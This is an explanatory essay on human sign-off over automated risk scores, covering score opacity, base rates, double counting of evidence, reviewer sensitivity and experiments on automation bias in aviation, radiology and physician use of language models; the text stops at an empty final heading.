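# Human review of automated risk scores and the limits of sign-off

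## From automated score to human signature

A risk score is a model's estimate, given as a number or grade, of how likely a case is to involve a bad outcome or a broken rule. Judges use these scores in sentencing, hospitals to identify patients likely to be readmitted, tax authorities to choose returns to audit, and child welfare agencies to decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Eiermann et al. (2026) explain in *Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores* that the models look for statistical patterns in old administrative records. Agencies commonly adopt them to supplement human judgment, not replace it, so a person reads the score and then makes or approves the decision.

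Lawmakers tend to treat the person who signs off on an automated score as a safeguard. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites more than forty government policies that require some human involvement in algorithmic decisions. How much protection this provides depends a good deal on what the person can see.

### One case, step by step

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk score at its child welfare hotline since 2016. Suppose a neighbour calls to say that the children next door are often left alone. State law lets the county either investigate or dismiss this kind of report (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024), and a call-screening worker decides which to do.

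The worker starts with the neighbour's account and the county's records on everyone connected with the report, which cover demographics, earlier child welfare cases and criminal history. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of this hotline, these records contain hundreds of data elements per case, which workers find hard to use systematically.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is a model that condenses the records into a single number, which estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. The model uses removal as a proxy for serious danger because court orders are recorded and much of what happens inside a home is not. The basis of the score is the data, the features (the variables that the model takes from the data) and the reasoning that lead to the number. The neighbour's account is independent evidence, meaning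 information about the case that the reviewer has and the model did not use.

The score runs from 1 to 20 and is easy to misread. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool, gives the probabilities behind the scores. A score of 1 meant a chance of removal below 0.5 percent, a 15 meant 14 percent, and a 20 meant 48 percent. So even a child with the highest score was slightly more likely to stay at home than to be removed. The screen showed the probability in a corner, but the workers seem to have discussed only the score.

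People at the institution then choose a threshold, the level at which they want something to happen. Allegheny's guidelines strongly encourage an investigation for the highest scores. A different threshold would send investigators to different families. An alert is a notice sent to a person when a score or rule crosses a threshold. Hotline workers handle every call, whatever its score, but many other systems send reviewers only the alerts, and nobody looks at the rest. Companies that develop AI models often work this way. They run a monitor, an automated system (often itself a language model) that reads model or user activity and flags what looks dangerous. Staff then triage the alerts, sorting them by urgency and deciding which to pursue, escalate or close.

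The reviewer now reads the case and signs. Sign-off is a required human approval before a recommendation takes effect or an alert is closed. An override is a decision that departs from the score's recommendation, such as when the worker dismisses the neighbour's report although the score recommends an investigation. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, defines override authority as the formal right to refuse, modify or replace an output. It adds that this right is worth little unless the institution is willing to accept the consequences when somebody uses it.

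Ideally, the worker would show appropriate reliance, following the score when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. One obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to take the lack of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong, instead of checking other available evidence. Psychologists have measured this bias in many experiments.

Last, the agency records the decision to investigate or dismiss, with a name and a date. The entry looks the same whether the worker weighed the neighbour's account against the records or glanced at the score and clicked. *LAAF* calls the first substantive review, in which the reviewer actively questions the evidence and the reasoning, and the second ceremonial sign-off. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human roles in AI systems, concludes that a system can have a human in its decision path and still lack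 human oversight.

### Why the basis stays hidden

A score is opaque when the reviewer cannot see or understand its basis. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016), the usual starting point for classifying the causes of opacity, distinguishes deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the way machine learning works at scale. Companies and states have more than one motive for secrecy, and some motives justify withholding the basis of a score from a reviewer better than others.

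Some scoring methods are kept secret for commercial reasons. COMPAS scores criminal defendants from one to ten on their risk of reoffending, and its developer, Northpointe, treats the method as a trade secret. Publishing a formula lets competitors copy it, and without some protection fewer companies might build such tools. Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge had sentenced to prison after seeing his high COMPAS scores, argued that he could not check a score's accuracy without knowing how it weighed the factors. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his challenge in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The court reasoned that Loomis had the same copy of the report as the judge and could correct any errors in the 21 questions and answers it listed, such as the number of his earlier arrests. It added that he could use other evidence to argue that the scores were inaccurate.

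This is a fair point about the inputs, but it doesn't address the weights. A defence expert had testified that the sentencing court did not know how COMPAS compared Loomis with other people, or even whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California. In response, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required any presentence report with a COMPAS score to warn the judge that the developer has kept the weighting secret, that nobody has yet validated the tool on a Wisconsin population, that some studies question whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, and that such tools need constant re-checking as populations change. These warnings alert the judge to the missing information but don't supply it. Citron (2016), in *(Un)Fairness of Risk Scores in Criminal Sentencing*, a comment from the day of the ruling, calls the scoring system a black box protected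 by trade secrecy. Nine US states had adopted risk assessment tools for criminal justice by 2016, according to CDT's *Trade Secrets and Algorithms as Barriers to Social Justice* (2017).

Tax authorities worry instead about gaming, since a taxpayer who knew exactly which pattern of deductions draws an audit could stay just short of it. The Internal Revenue Code, the US tax statute, therefore exempts the standards for choosing returns to examine from disclosure requirements if the Secretary of the Treasury determines that disclosure would seriously impair enforcement. A lawyer at the IRS (2019), the US tax agency, told a colleague who had asked about evidence in a lawsuit that the agency would also withhold a taxpayer's DIF score, the number it uses in selecting returns for audit. The obvious objection is that the government decides for itself when secrecy is necessary, while a taxpayer singled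 out by a faulty formula has no way to find out. The gaming argument is also weaker where people cannot change the inputs. COMPAS scores, for example, rest largely on criminal history, which defendants cannot change even if they know how it is weighted.

Privacy is another motive for withholding information. A full account of the neighbour's case in Allegheny would expose the records of every adult and child connected with the report. But agencies sometimes claim a greater privacy risk than they can show. In *Long v. U.S.*, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounted an earlier dispute over government data tapes. It had found that the agency failed to establish a serious risk that anyone could use the tapes to identify individuals indirectly. While that dispute was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed the rule on audit standards, which is based on enforcement rather than privacy.

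These are mainly reasons for keeping the basis of a score from outsiders. They don't obviously apply to the reviewer, who often already has access to confidential files and could see the basis under the same duty of confidentiality, although each additional person who knows an audit formula might leak it. In the COMPAS case, however, the judge was as much an outsider as the defendant because the secret belonged to a vendor.

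Sometimes the problem is the reviewer's lack of training rather than concealment. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), a case study of a child welfare agency, found that caseworkers used two assessment tools daily without recognising them as algorithmic systems. One of the tools, CANS, rates a child's behaviour, risks and needs over the previous 30 days. Once the participants understood which part was automated, they began to raise other ambiguities, and fifteen of them (75 percent) recognised that the agency's decision tools meant different things in different contexts. Judges are in a similar position. A separate opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* quotes the federal judge Richard Posner, who wrote that most judges are generalists and increasingly face complexities that they have difficulty understanding. Agencies have some excuse for the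 lack of training, because caseworkers learn to read families through years of experience, and studying statistics would leave them less time for other things.

Training has its limits too. Burrell observes that with enough data and computing power, the number of features in a model grows far beyond what a person can easily grasp. For some models, even the designers cannot say how the model reached a particular result, so publishing the code would not help the reviewer much. An institution may reasonably answer that if the complicated model finds more children in danger than a simple one would, giving it up would also harm children. Researchers have tested by experiment whether a simplified explanation alongside the score can make up for the reviewer's limited understanding of the model.

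### What the signature is supposed to do

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person might play in an automated decision. Four of these roles matter most for sign-off.

People usually expect a reviewer, first of all, to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud without human involvement. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check and, if no answer came, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93 percent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent where a human reviewer had taken part. The two groups may have contained different sorts of cases, and 44 percent is still a poor result for human review. After a lawsuit, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud determination.

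Reviewers are also meant to add context. A model's estimate of the risk of a medical treatment may be accurate only for patients who can have a blood transfusion if something goes wrong. The estimate is misleading for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows the patient can adjust for that. Crootof and colleagues caution that every case is special in some way, and that a reviewer who adjusts all of them gives up the benefit of treating like cases alike.

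A signature also makes a named person responsible for the decision. This seems fair when that person had the power, information, judgment and time to decide differently. Without these, the signature may only give people someone to blame.

Finally, human review gives the person affected someone to appeal to. A parent who faces an investigation, or a prisoner denied parole, may want to hear reasons and respond to them, and a person can give reasons where many models cannot. For this to work, the reviewer has to understand why the system made its recommendation. Otherwise the explanation is, as Crootof and colleagues put it, "little more than a post hoc rationalization".

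These jobs make very different demands. Catching errors takes time and evidence, while assigning responsibility on paper takes only a signature. A sign-off rule can therefore look successful at one job and fail at the others. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans now in the loop mainly serve to show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an agency scores 10,000 cases, of which 100 are real problems. The base rate, or the share of all cases that are real problems, is therefore 1 percent. The score flags 90 of the real problems and 5 percent of the 9,900 harmless cases, which is 495. Only flagged cases go to a reviewer.

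| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real problem | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The reviewer receives 585 alerts, and 90 of them, or 15.4 percent, are real. The score finds nine real problems in ten and wrongly flags only one harmless case in twenty, but harmless cases outnumber real problems by 99 to 1, so even this small error rate produces 495 false alarms.

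A reviewer who acts on wrong automated advice makes a commission error. Someone who approved all 585 alerts without reading them would make 495 of these. An omission error is a missed problem that the automated system did not flag, and the table has ten. A reviewer who sorted every alert correctly would make no commission errors but would still miss these ten, because they are among the 9,415 cases that no reviewer sees. The agency could lower the threshold to send some of them to the reviewer, but this would usually send more harmless cases too.

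## What a reviewer can add when the basis of a score is hidden

### A reviewer who sees only the score

Suppose that the reviewer in the worked example sees only the model's score for each case. The only decision left is how high the score must be before the agency acts, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a real problem is nine times as bad as investigating a harmless case, the agency should act whenever the chance of a real problem is above 10 percent. At 10 percent, there are nine harmless cases for every real one, so investigating and not investigating do equal harm on average.

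A computer can apply this threshold by itself. The reviewer could improve on it only by treating cases with the same score differently, but has no information that distinguishes them, so any such choice would be arbitrary. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) measure the value of information by how much it could reduce the expected loss from mistakes if someone used it perfectly. They value AI advice by what it adds to the information a person already has. A reviewer's potential contribution can be calculated in the same way, as the value of the score and the reviewer's information together minus the value of the score alone. This is zero for a reviewer who knows only the score.

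The agency may have set the threshold badly, and an experienced reviewer might notice that too many harmless cases come through. But in that case it would be better to change the threshold for every case than to let each reviewer apply their own.

### Adding evidence from the file

A reviewer who also has independent evidence can do better than the threshold. The calculation is easiest in odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

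posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how often such evidence appears in real problems, divided by how often it appears in harmless cases. Each further piece of independent evidence multiplies the odds again by its own likelihood ratio.

In the worked example, 90 of the 585 alerts are real and 495 are harmless, so the prior odds of a real problem are 90 to 495, or 2 to 11. The reviewer opens the file on one of these alerts and it looks innocent. Suppose that 330 of the 495 harmless alerts (two-thirds) have files like this, but only 12 of the 90 real ones (two-fifteenths) do. The likelihood ratio is then 1/5, which lowers the odds to 2 to 55 and the chance of a real problem from 15.4 percent to about 3.5 percent. Counting the alerts directly gives the same answer,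 since 12 of the 342 with innocent-looking files are real.

Only 12 of the 342 cases involve a real problem. That is about 3.5 percent, which is below the 10 percent threshold, so the reviewer should dismiss each case. Dismissing them all would miss 12 problems but spare 330 harmless people an investigation, which is the better outcome if missing a problem is nine times as bad as investigating a harmless person.

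Evidence can also raise the odds. The other 243 alerts have suspicious files, and 78 of them, or 32 percent, are real. Suppose the agency takes a drastic step, such as stopping a family's benefits, only when the chance is above 25 percent. An alert and a suspicious file together reach that level, but neither does alone. A suspicious file alone would raise the 1 percent base rate to only 2.6 percent, if such files are equally strong evidence outside the alerts. Amin and colleagues make the same point about a rare disease that neither a doctor nor an AI system could diagnose confidently enough to treat without the other.

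### Counting the same evidence twice

All this assumes that the model did not use the file. If it did, and used it properly, the score already accounts for the file's innocent appearance. Something else in the data must have outweighed it, and the chance of a real problem is still 15.4 percent. A reviewer who multiplies the odds by 1/5 anyway counts the same evidence twice. For every 100 alerts dismissed on this reasoning, the reviewer expects to miss three or four real problems but misses about fifteen.

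The reviewer therefore needs to know whether the model used the file, which is impossible to tell if the basis of the score is hidden. With the threshold at 10 percent, the reviewer should dismiss the case if the file is new evidence and investigate if it isn't. A reviewer who thinks the two equally likely can only settle on an estimate halfway between, roughly 9 percent, which is wrong either way.

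In most real cases, the reviewer's information is probably partly new to the model and partly not. The Allegheny model does not use the neighbour's account, but if the neighbour mentions an arrest that is also in the county's records, that part of the account is not new. Even a list of the model's inputs would not fully show which information is new. A model without access to a family's income might have data on the benefits they receive, which convey much the same information.

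Amin and colleagues define overlap as the fraction of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person already knows, and they assume that people treat the AI's advice as if there were no overlap. In their model, when the overlap is small, people still do better with the advice than without it. When it is moderate, advice from a strong enough system helps, but advice from a weak one makes decisions worse because the harm from double counting outweighs the little people learn. When it is large, combining the two is never best, and either the person or the AI should decide alone. In all three cases, the AI alone eventually does best if systems keep improving and people never learn to use them better. The assumption that people never learn is a strong one, since they might well learn if they received feedback on their mistakes.

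### How radiologists combined an X-ray with a model's prediction

The theory predicts that even useful advice can make an expert worse. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients.

The advice came from CheXpert, a model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It estimates the probability of each of several conditions from the image alone. Radiologists usually also have the patient's clinical history, including the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The history can change the likely diagnosis. For example, a cloudy patch on the lung is often pus from pneumonia, but if the patient has no cough, it is more likely to be blood, and cancer becomes a more likely cause.

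The radiologists read cases under four conditions, with or without the model's predictions and with or without the patient's history. Most read different patients' cases in each condition. Another group read the same cases in all four, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget what they had seen. The rest read each case without the model and then again with it. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

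By this measure, the model was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Its advice reduced the average gap between their estimates and the model's by 18 percent, but it did not improve their accuracy on average. The clinical history reduced their average distance from the specialists' answer by 4 percent, so the radiologists could use information that the model lacked.

The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The advice helped when the model predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and did harm when the prediction was uncertain. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would not do worse, on average, with more of it, so the harm must come from how the radiologists used the advice.

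To identify the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of the odds rule to the radiologists' estimates. In logarithms, multiplying odds becomes adding, and each source of evidence can have its own weight:

log posterior odds = b × log likelihood ratio of the model's prediction + d × log odds from the radiologist's own reading

Someone who combines the evidence correctly gives a weight of 1 to both the model's prediction (b) and their own reading (d). In the version that fitted best, b was only 0.26 and d was 0.88, so a prediction that should multiply the odds by ten multiplies them by about 1.8. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, because the radiologists gave the model's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading. People usually fear that automated advice will be given too much weight.

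Giving the advice too little weight cannot explain the harm, however, because a person who moves a short way in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth. In the best-fitting version, the radiologists also treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the chance of a rare condition at 60 percent, and the model then gives 30 percent. Because 30 percent is well above the base rate, someone who takes it as fresh evidence will go above 60. But it is a second, lower estimate from the same image, so it is probably a reason to go below 60. When the model's prediction was between 20 and 60 percent, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, while correct updating would have lowered them.

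The researchers had told the radiologists that the model used only the X-ray, shown them fifty examples of its output, and made them pass a comprehension test. The radiologists therefore knew which evidence they shared with the model, but most apparently still failed to allow for the overlap. This suggests that listing a model's inputs may not be enough to stop reviewers from counting the same evidence twice, although the experiment had no comparison group without this information. A reviewer who doesn't know the inputs could not correct for the overlap.

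There are some reasons for caution. The researchers registered the main comparison in advance, but not this analysis of the radiologists' reasoning. The radiologists also varied a lot, and 48 percent of them did better on average with the advice. They got no feedback that could have taught them how far to trust the model.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether radiologists, the model or both should read each X-ray, given how the radiologists actually behaved. They found that, for cloudy patches on the lung, radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases if a missed diagnosis is very harmful, and in most of those they should not see the model's prediction. The model should decide the rest alone. This fits poorly with sign-off, where the reviewer normally sees the recommendation from the start. If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, they should have been shown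 the prediction far more often.

### Testing whether experts know something the model doesn't

A reviewer who combines evidence badly may still have evidence that the model lacks. Comparing the reviewer's accuracy with the model's won't reveal this, because an expert can have extra information and still make worse predictions overall. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a statistical test for such information and tried it on emergency room doctors.

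The data covered 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute bleeding in the gut. A doctor had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, is the sum of points for nine inputs, including pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. Its formula is public, but it leaves out some things a doctor can learn by asking, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners.

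The doctors were less accurate than a simple cutoff on the score would have been. They admitted 86 percent of the patients, but only about 42 percent of all patients went on to need urgent treatment for the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. The doctors' decisions were correct for 55 percent of patients. Admitting everyone with a score above 2 would have been correct for 66 percent, and would still have included 97 percent of the patients in danger, compared with the doctors' 99 percent.

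Alur and colleagues looked for pairs of patients with identical values on all nine inputs. They then swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair at random, and repeated this to make 1,000 shuffled versions of the data. If the doctors had used no useful information beyond the nine inputs, the shuffled decisions would fit the outcomes about as well as the real ones.

Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on the nine inputs, swapping the doctor's decisions within each pair would have made them worse in 42 pairs and better in only 2. In the other 956, a swap would have changed nothing, because the doctor made the same decision for both patients or both had the same outcome. A result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. No model that uses only these nine inputs could capture everything the doctors were using.

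An agency that doesn't know a score's inputs cannot match cases on them. It could match cases on the score itself, which Alur and colleagues mention as a special case of their test. A positive result would show that reviewers add information to the score, but not whether that information comes from new evidence or from inputs the model used badly. The agency would also need reliable outcomes, and the test does not account for decisions that change the outcome. This is a serious problem at a child welfare hotline, because a judge is unlikely to order a child's removal without an investigation.

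### Why agreement rates prove little

Most institutions have no such test and instead measure how often reviewers agree with the score, as researchers have done in courts and child welfare agencies. If 200 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong, a careful reviewer might override 100 of the wrong ones and no others. A bored reviewer might override 100 recommendations at random, without looking at the cases. Both would agree with the score 99 percent of the time.

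The careful reviewer cuts the number of errors from 200 to 100. The bored reviewer corrects about 2 errors but overturns about 98 sound recommendations, which leaves 296 errors, more than there would be with no review.

An agreement rate combines a reviewer's sensitivity and response bias. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) distinguishes the two using signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how willing the reviewer is to intervene, given the same apparent evidence of an error.

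Calculating sensitivity takes two numbers. The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and the false alarm rate is the share of right ones that the reviewer overrides. *Can we trust the judge*, a proposal for measuring how well people judge debates, gives the usual formula:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 1 percent becomes −2.33. The bored reviewer's hit rate and false alarm rate are both 1 percent, so the reviewer's sensitivity is zero.

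The table shows three hypothetical reviewers who all have a sensitivity of 2.33 and differ only in their willingness to intervene. Each reviews the same 10,000 recommendations, 200 of which are wrong.

| Willingness to intervene | Errors caught | Sound recommendations overturned | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 44 (22%) | 10 (0.1%) | 166 |
| Medium | 100 (50%) | 98 (1%) | 198 |
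| High | 170 (85%) | 980 (10%) | 1,010 |

The reviewer with medium willingness catches half of the errors and rarely overturns a sound recommendation, but hardly reduces the total because sound recommendations are far more common than wrong ones. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would move them down the table without making them better at spotting errors. It might still be worth doing where a missed error is far more harmful than a needless override.

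Hiding the basis of a score mainly reduces the reviewer's sensitivity. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists the ability to detect relevant cues as one precondition for successful monitoring. Bad interfaces, short viewing times and lack of training can all make cues harder to detect. A reviewer who cannot see the basis may have no cues to detect. For example, if the model has mixed up the records of two people with the same name, the score may look ordinary.

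Langer and colleagues extend the approach to unfair outputs. This requires someone to choose a standard of fairness first, because without one there is no way to identify errors or calculate a hit rate. Inaccurate outputs don't require that choice, but an agency still needs to know which recommendations were wrong. Where the truth comes out late or never, the agency can slip in test cases with known answers.

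### Measuring appropriate reliance

Researchers usually count accepting a wrong recommendation as over-reliance and rejecting a correct one as under-reliance. This ignores what the person would have done without the advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes measures that compare people's decisions before and after they see the advice. Relative AI reliance, for instance, is the proportion of cases in which a person who was initially wrong switches to a correct recommendation. An ordinary sign-off record contains only the final decision, so nobody could calculate that proportion from it.

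Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of over-reliance confuses a reviewer's belief about how often the AI is right with the reviewer's choice in the case at hand. Suppose a score is right nine times in ten and the reviewer has nothing else to go on. Following it every time is sensible, but the usual definition counts the one case in ten where the score is wrong as over-reliance.

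Guo and colleagues instead consider only cases in which the person's own judgment differs from the AI's recommendation, and define reliance as the share of those cases in which the person follows the AI. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and chooses between the two judgments. A person can do worse than this ideal by following the AI too often or too rarely, which they call reliance loss, or by following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss.

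Suppose a reviewer and a score disagree about 100 yes-or-no cases, and the score is right in 70 of them. Always following the score gives 70 correct decisions. The ideal decision-maker follows it in 80 cases and gets 80 of the 100 decisions right. The actual reviewer also follows it in 80 cases but chooses them at random, and gets about 62 right. The reviewer follows the score as often as the ideal decision-maker does, so there is no reliance loss. The whole shortfall of about 18 is discrimination loss, and the agency would do better without the reviewer.

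Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in data from an earlier experiment, in which people answered questions from the US law school admission test with AI advice. The original researchers had suspected that people relied on the AI too much. Participants did follow it somewhat too often, but most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI that was much better at it than they were. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the people's own judgments, so the experiment could hardly have shown human review to be useful. The ideal is hard to estimate when nearly every case is unique, and the main estimates are probably too high, but Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more conservative method.

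If most of the loss comes from following the AI in the wrong cases, general advice to trust it more, or to trust it less, will not help much. Guo and colleagues suggest giving people information that helps them tell when the AI is likely to succeed and when it is likely to fail. An agency could publish a score's past error rates for different kinds of case without revealing the formula.

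## Why people follow automated advice: the experiments

A reviewer who follows a wrong score may have had no better evidence, or may have had evidence against the score and not used it. An agency's records rarely show which. Experimenters can distinguish the two cases by planting errors in automated advice and making sure participants can catch them.

This research began in aviation, where computers had taken over much of the work of navigating, saving fuel and detecting faults. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, working with NASA, ran experiments on what they called automation bias. Aviation researchers also described complacency, in which crews stop checking because they assume everything is fine. Most researchers treated the two ideas separately until Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed them in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and proposed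 a single model of both.

### A flight simulator with planted errors

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published the first direct comparison of people working with and without an automated aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students each completed eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on the map. There were 100 of these events.

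Half of the students also had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The researchers warned these students that the aid was not completely reliable, but said that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The students could therefore catch every error by checking the instruments, but a reviewer with an opaque score can rarely do the same.

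Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 3 percent of them. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65 percent of the time. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. The students didn't think the aid was infallible. On average, they guessed its instructions were right 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent.

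Even so, the aid improved performance overall. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The middle row is the last row minus the first.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid worked | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events where the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid led to about eleven more correct responses on the routine events and about six fewer on the events where it failed. If the students had kept responding in the same way, it would have done more harm than good once it failed in more than about a fifth of events. The same would have been true if a mistake during a failure did twice as much damage as a routine mistake, which is easy to imagine in a cockpit.

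Professional pilots made mistakes similar to those of the students, who were flying for course credit and might not have cared much. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the engine display showed a false fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other signs of an engine fire, but nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that it would be safer to leave the engine running if there were no other signs.

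Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots in simulated flights with automation failures often "remembered" seeing expected signs that had not been there. Some pilots may therefore not have realised that they had skipped the check. This is a problem for any sign-off procedure that asks reviewers to confirm what they looked at, because a reviewer could honestly confirm a check that never took place.

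### From gauges to judgments

Later experiments gave people harder tasks, with no gauge they could check. In laboratory studies of risk scores, Green and Chen found that a score can change how much weight people give to risk compared with other considerations, as Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) report in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*. In a bail decision, for example, someone who has just read a risk score might think more about reoffending and less about the harm of jailing a person before trial. The score could then work against the policy's aims even if it made people's predictions more accurate.

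Dratsch and colleagues (2023) planted wrong grades in front of 27 radiologists. The radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting the grades, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly:

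| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls are large, but they probably overstate the harm because the comparison is with correct suggestions, which may have helped the radiologists. Someone reading the same images with no suggestion might have scored below 80 percent.

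More recent trials have used language models, which give their advice in prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, although none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received advice without errors. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's advice on some of the cases. NEJM Clinician reports that the physicians who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

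About 70 percent of the physicians in this trial consulted ChatGPT, so the difference between the groups may understate the effect on those who read the bad advice. The trial is still relevant even though much stronger models have appeared since. It tested how physicians responded to errors that the researchers had written, and a better model would still make some mistakes.

A second trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested warnings as a remedy. The researchers gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of them. Some physicians also saw two warnings. One gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. The other was a traffic light with an accuracy rating for the advice on each case, averaged from three other language models.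 Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light showed physicians which pieces of advice to doubt, so the result fits the earlier finding by Guo and colleagues that people lose most by following AI in the wrong cases. But the trial showed both warnings together, so it cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. It also had no group with error-free advice, so it cannot show how much of the harm from wrong advice the warnings prevented.

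### Saving effort

The simplest explanation for these errors is that checking takes work. The aid in Skitka's simulator gave 94 instructions, 88 of them correct, so a student who checked every one would have found an error about once in sixteen checks. Skipping most of the checks is reasonable when mistakes do little harm.

However, a student who followed a wrong instruction might have looked at the gauges and believed the computer anyway. To separate this from failing to look, Skitka wrote scenarios that included the gauge readings. She asked 70 students to imagine flying a twin-engine plane. The computer reports a fire in the first engine, but the gauges show that the first is normal and the second is failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, which varied the distance to the nearest airport and stated how often the computer and the gauges were right.

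Most students followed whichever source was more reliable. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. The students did not side with the computer more often than its reliability justified, which they would have done if they discounted other evidence when a computer contradicted it. Skitka concluded that the errors in the simulator came mainly from failing to check.

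In two more scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power plant, one source recommended a shutdown and the other indicated that nothing was wrong. People tended to side with whichever source recommended action. At the nuclear plant, the average was 0.36 towards the computer when the computer recommended a shutdown, and 0.38 towards the gauges when the gauges did. The simulator's aid had always told students to act, while the gauges often showed that no action was needed, so some of the commission errors may reflect a preference for action. A reviewer with an alert is in much the same position, since an alert normally calls for action.

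Skitka tested whether telling people to check the aid's instructions would make them do so. Another 144 students took part, working alone or in crews of two. She told one group that they could verify the instructions and another that they must. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

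Neither the reminder on the screen nor the order to verify made a difference. Teaching students about the two kinds of error helped somewhat. They followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 among students with the ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events as everyone else. This may be because a missing instruction, unlike a wrong one, gives people nothing to check and no reason to look at any particular moment.

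In Skitka's experiment, adding a second crew member did not reduce either kind of error. People often put in less effort when they share a task, and it seems that adding a second person can make each less likely to check. Requiring two signatures might therefore not reduce errors either, although Skitka's second crew members were also busy with multiplication problems.

### Treating the machine as an authority

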